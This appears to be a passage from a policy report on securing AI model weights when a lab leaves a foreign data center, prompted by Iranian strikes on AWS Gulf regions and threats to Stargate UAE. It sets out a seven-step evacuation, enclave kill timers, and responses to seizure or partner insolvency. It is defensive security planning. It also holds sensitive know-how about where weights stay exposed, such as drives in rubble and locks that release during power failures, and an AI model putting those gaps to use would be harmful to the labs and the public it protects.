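On 15 September, AWS acknowledged that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Both regions still had major outages on 18 November, more than eight months after the first strike. Most customers had moved to other regions before the losses became permanent.

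### The threat to Stargate UAE

On 3 April Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps published a video with satellite images of Stargate UAE, according to Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026). The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that the video threatened the site with "complete and utter annihilation", but only if the United States attacked Iranian civilian infrastructure. The Guard Corps had also named 18 technology companies as "legitimate targets", including four of the project's partners (G42, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco), according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026).

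Reuters reported on 11 September that the UAE was revising its plans for the 5-gigawatt campus. Four sources said the project would now probably become a network of data centers around the country, with air defenses and some buildings underground. Two sources said the first phase would go ahead with some added protection from air attack, and confirmed that it is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. G42 replied that work was "progressing as planned" and that the details were under continuous review. The Straits Times quoted OpenAI as saying it was making "good progress on the infrastructure and adoption priorities".

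Spreading out the campus would limit the damage from any one strike, but the lab would have more doors, guards and drives to keep track of. An underground hall is harder to bomb, but its tunnel is the only way in, and someone else could take control of it. Brookings doubts that hardening can reliably protect a site from sustained swarms of cheap drones or from attacks on its power supply.

### Why a strike is also a security problem

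A damaged data center can still contain readable weights. AWS said it was "unable to restore access" to customers' data, but some drives may have survived. Someone with the time to take a drive out of the rubble might recover data that AWS could not. AWS has not reported any such theft, and encryption would make many stolen drives useless. But a lab would still need to know which of its drives had survived and where they were.

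An evacuation also leaves the servers unguarded, and they may keep running on batteries or generators with unencrypted model weights in memory. If the power fails, cameras may stop recording, and many electronic locks release so that people can escape a fire.

AWS said its recovery in Bahrain required work on the building, cooling and power, and coordination with local authorities. A similar recovery at a partner's site would bring in firefighters, soldiers, electricians and salvage crews the lab has never vetted. The host state could add its own specialists to any of those groups, and the lab would be in a poor position to object.

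In their published replies to Reuters, neither G42 nor OpenAI said what would happen to model weights in an attack. Anthropic used to promise that it would delete weights after a security failure it could not remedy, but that would be hard to do if the company could no longer reach the weights. A lab has good reason to keep the details of an evacuation plan secret, so an assessor should ask to read the plan in confidence and find out who can activate it at night and when staff last rehearsed it.

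### Seven steps for leaving a site

In an orderly departure, the lab would take these steps:

1. Stop sending new weights. The lab can do this from abroad, and it should halt updates and customized versions too, so that the list of files to account for stops growing.
2. Move users. The lab can also do this from abroad, by sending new requests to other sites while the replies in progress finish.
3. Revoke the keys. If the lab's own server holds them, nobody needs to be on site. Each site should have its own key, so that the lab can destroy one without disabling the model elsewhere.
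4. Clear the memory. Machines that have already decrypted the weights don't need the key again. The lab can order them to wipe the weights and shut down, but if the connection is dead, someone on site has to cut the power, including the batteries and generators.
5. Destroy the drives. This takes people and a shredder on site. Drilling a hole through a modern drive can leave some of its memory chips intact.
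6. Account for the hardware. Staff on site compare serial numbers with the inventory, including spares and parts away for repair.
7. Get confirmation from a second party. Someone who did not do the work, and does not answer to the partner, checks the records and the remains. Video helps, but the checker should also have a trusted witness in the room.

The lab can't count on carrying out the remote steps after a strike. *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), from the database company MongoDB, reported that MongoDB customers' workloads in the Bahrain region could not be modified, moved or backed up. MongoDB runs its service on AWS, so it was in much the same position as a lab using someone else's machines.

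A timer could deal with part of this problem. Each enclave would request permission from the lab's server once an hour to continue, and would wipe the weights and stop if it got no reply. A cable fault lasting more than an hour would then shut down the example site, and each further hour would cost $360,000 in sales. The lab could use a longer interval in quiet periods and shorten it to ten minutes when it received a warning. The timer has to run inside the enclave because the operator controls the host machine's ordinary clock. The timer would not stop specialists who had already broken into a running machine.

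### The example site with six hours' warning

Suppose the example site has 16,000 servers, each with four chips and four drives, and uses confidential computing with hourly timers. The lab's server at home holds the keys. The lab has 11 escorts on site, each working with one technician, and together they can remove, record and shred 660 drives an hour. The lab's other sites have room for 30% of the traffic.

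At that rate, destroying all 64,000 drives would take 97 hours, so the lab has to prepare much earlier. If it has only ever stored weights on 2,000 marked drives, the same teams can finish in about three hours.

| Step | With six hours' warning | With no warning and no connection |
|---|---|---|
| Stop new weights | First minute | At once |
| Move users | Within 30 minutes; 70% of the traffic has nowhere to go | Replies in progress fail; 30% of new traffic moves |
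| Revoke keys | Minute 31 | At once |
| Clear memory | By the end of the first hour | Within an hour, if the timers work |
| Destroy drives | Hours 1 to 4, marked drives only | When it is safe to enter |
| Account for hardware | Hours 4 to 5, marked drives only | Days or weeks later |
| Second-party confirmation | By 5 hours 30 minutes | Weeks later, or never |

Disconnecting the site's users is quick, because an average reply of 500 tokens takes ten seconds to finish. Finding capacity for them elsewhere is harder, and losing 70% of the site's traffic would cost about $6 million a day in sales.

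The six-hour schedule would also require people to stand beside a shredder in a building that may soon be bombed. Escorts and technicians should go to a shelter as soon as the danger requires it, even if most of the drives are still in the racks. The lab should therefore treat the last three steps as extra protection and make sure that the first four are enough on their own. If a drive that held readable weights is missing afterward, the lab should treat the loss as a suspected theft and start its incident reports.

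### If the host state seizes the site

The lab may get no warning of a seizure, and the police can detain the people who could shred the drives. Asking those people to do it could also expose them to prosecution for destroying evidence. The lab should first revoke the keys and clear the memory from abroad, then move users.

A lab's announcement that it is leaving may prompt a seizure. In July 2023 Russia took control of the local businesses of Danone, the French food company, and Carlsberg, the Danish brewer, while both companies were arranging to sell them. A lab that expects a hostile reaction should finish the remote steps before it tells the partner, if local law still allows it. Once officials have served an order to preserve the machines, wiping them may be a crime in the host state, so the lab needs legal advice on this before it sends any weights.

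### If relations break down for good

A slow breakdown gives the lab time to carry out all seven steps but also makes them easy to keep putting off. The host state might refuse visas to the lab's inspectors one month and expel an escort the next. The partner might begin urgent repairs without supervision. None of these would look serious enough to justify closing a site that earns $8.64 million a day.

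The lab can avoid arguing about each incident by setting limits in advance. For example, it could stop sending new models if its inspectors have been unable to enter for 14 days, and revoke the keys after 30. Stopping new models would cause little disruption, because the site can keep serving the older model, which gradually becomes less valuable to a thief.

The lab's home government could also force it to leave, as the June 2026 order to Anthropic suggests. In that case, the lab should check that the order allows its staff to stay long enough to destroy the drives.

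### If the partner becomes insolvent

An insolvent partner may be willing to help but unable to, because a court-appointed administrator would control the building and have a duty to preserve assets for the creditors. When the British IT company 2e2 collapsed in 2013, its administrators asked data center customers for nearly £1 million to keep the facilities running while those customers recovered their data.

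Creditors could claim the partner's hardware, so the lab at the example site should buy the 2,000 marked drives itself, which would give it a strong argument for removing or shredding them. It should also set aside enough money for a few months of guards and electricity, since unpaid guards may leave and the lab can't finish its inventory without power.

A state-linked partner is less likely to go bankrupt than a young private company, because the state may rescue it. But a rescue could change who runs the partner, in which case the lab would need to review its access list again.

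### Whether a lab would leave in time

A lab that relies on a site has a strong reason to wait, because computing power is scarce. Justin Copie, who runs an AWS partner company, stressed this scarcity in an interview for *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Copie's business benefits from Amazon's expansion, but Anthropic has also told investors that demand exceeds its supply.

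Money from the host state makes it even harder for a lab to leave. OpenAI was seeking Gulf investment in November, seven months after Iran threatened Stargate UAE by name, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026). Combs (2026) reports in *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* that a speaker at a June forum said major companies "aren't going to walk away" from investing in the Gulf.

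Having many sites may help a lab withstand the loss of one, and AWS's experience partly supports this. Most of its Bahrain customers moved to other regions, but they had several weeks between the first strike and the April shutdown, and AWS had room for them elsewhere. Several sites in the same country would share a host government and many of the same military threats, so the UAE's redesign would not make it much easier for a lab to leave.

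Spare capacity matters more than the number of sites. If a foreign site provides a tenth of a lab's computing power, the lab can close it without turning users away only if its sites are no more than 90% busy on average. If the site provides half, the limit is 50%. A lab short of chips will usually be well above either limit, so at present the argument about dependence is stronger.

A lab can still reduce the problem by limiting how much of its traffic depends on one host state and deciding in advance which users would lose service first. It should also take the site offline for a day each year as practice. OpenAI may have had an unusually good opportunity to secure such terms at Stargate UAE. In September, Tom's Hardware cited a Wall Street Journal report that no lease had been signed, although OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the campus. If that is still true, OpenAI can write an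 evacuation plan into the lease before it serves any users from the site.
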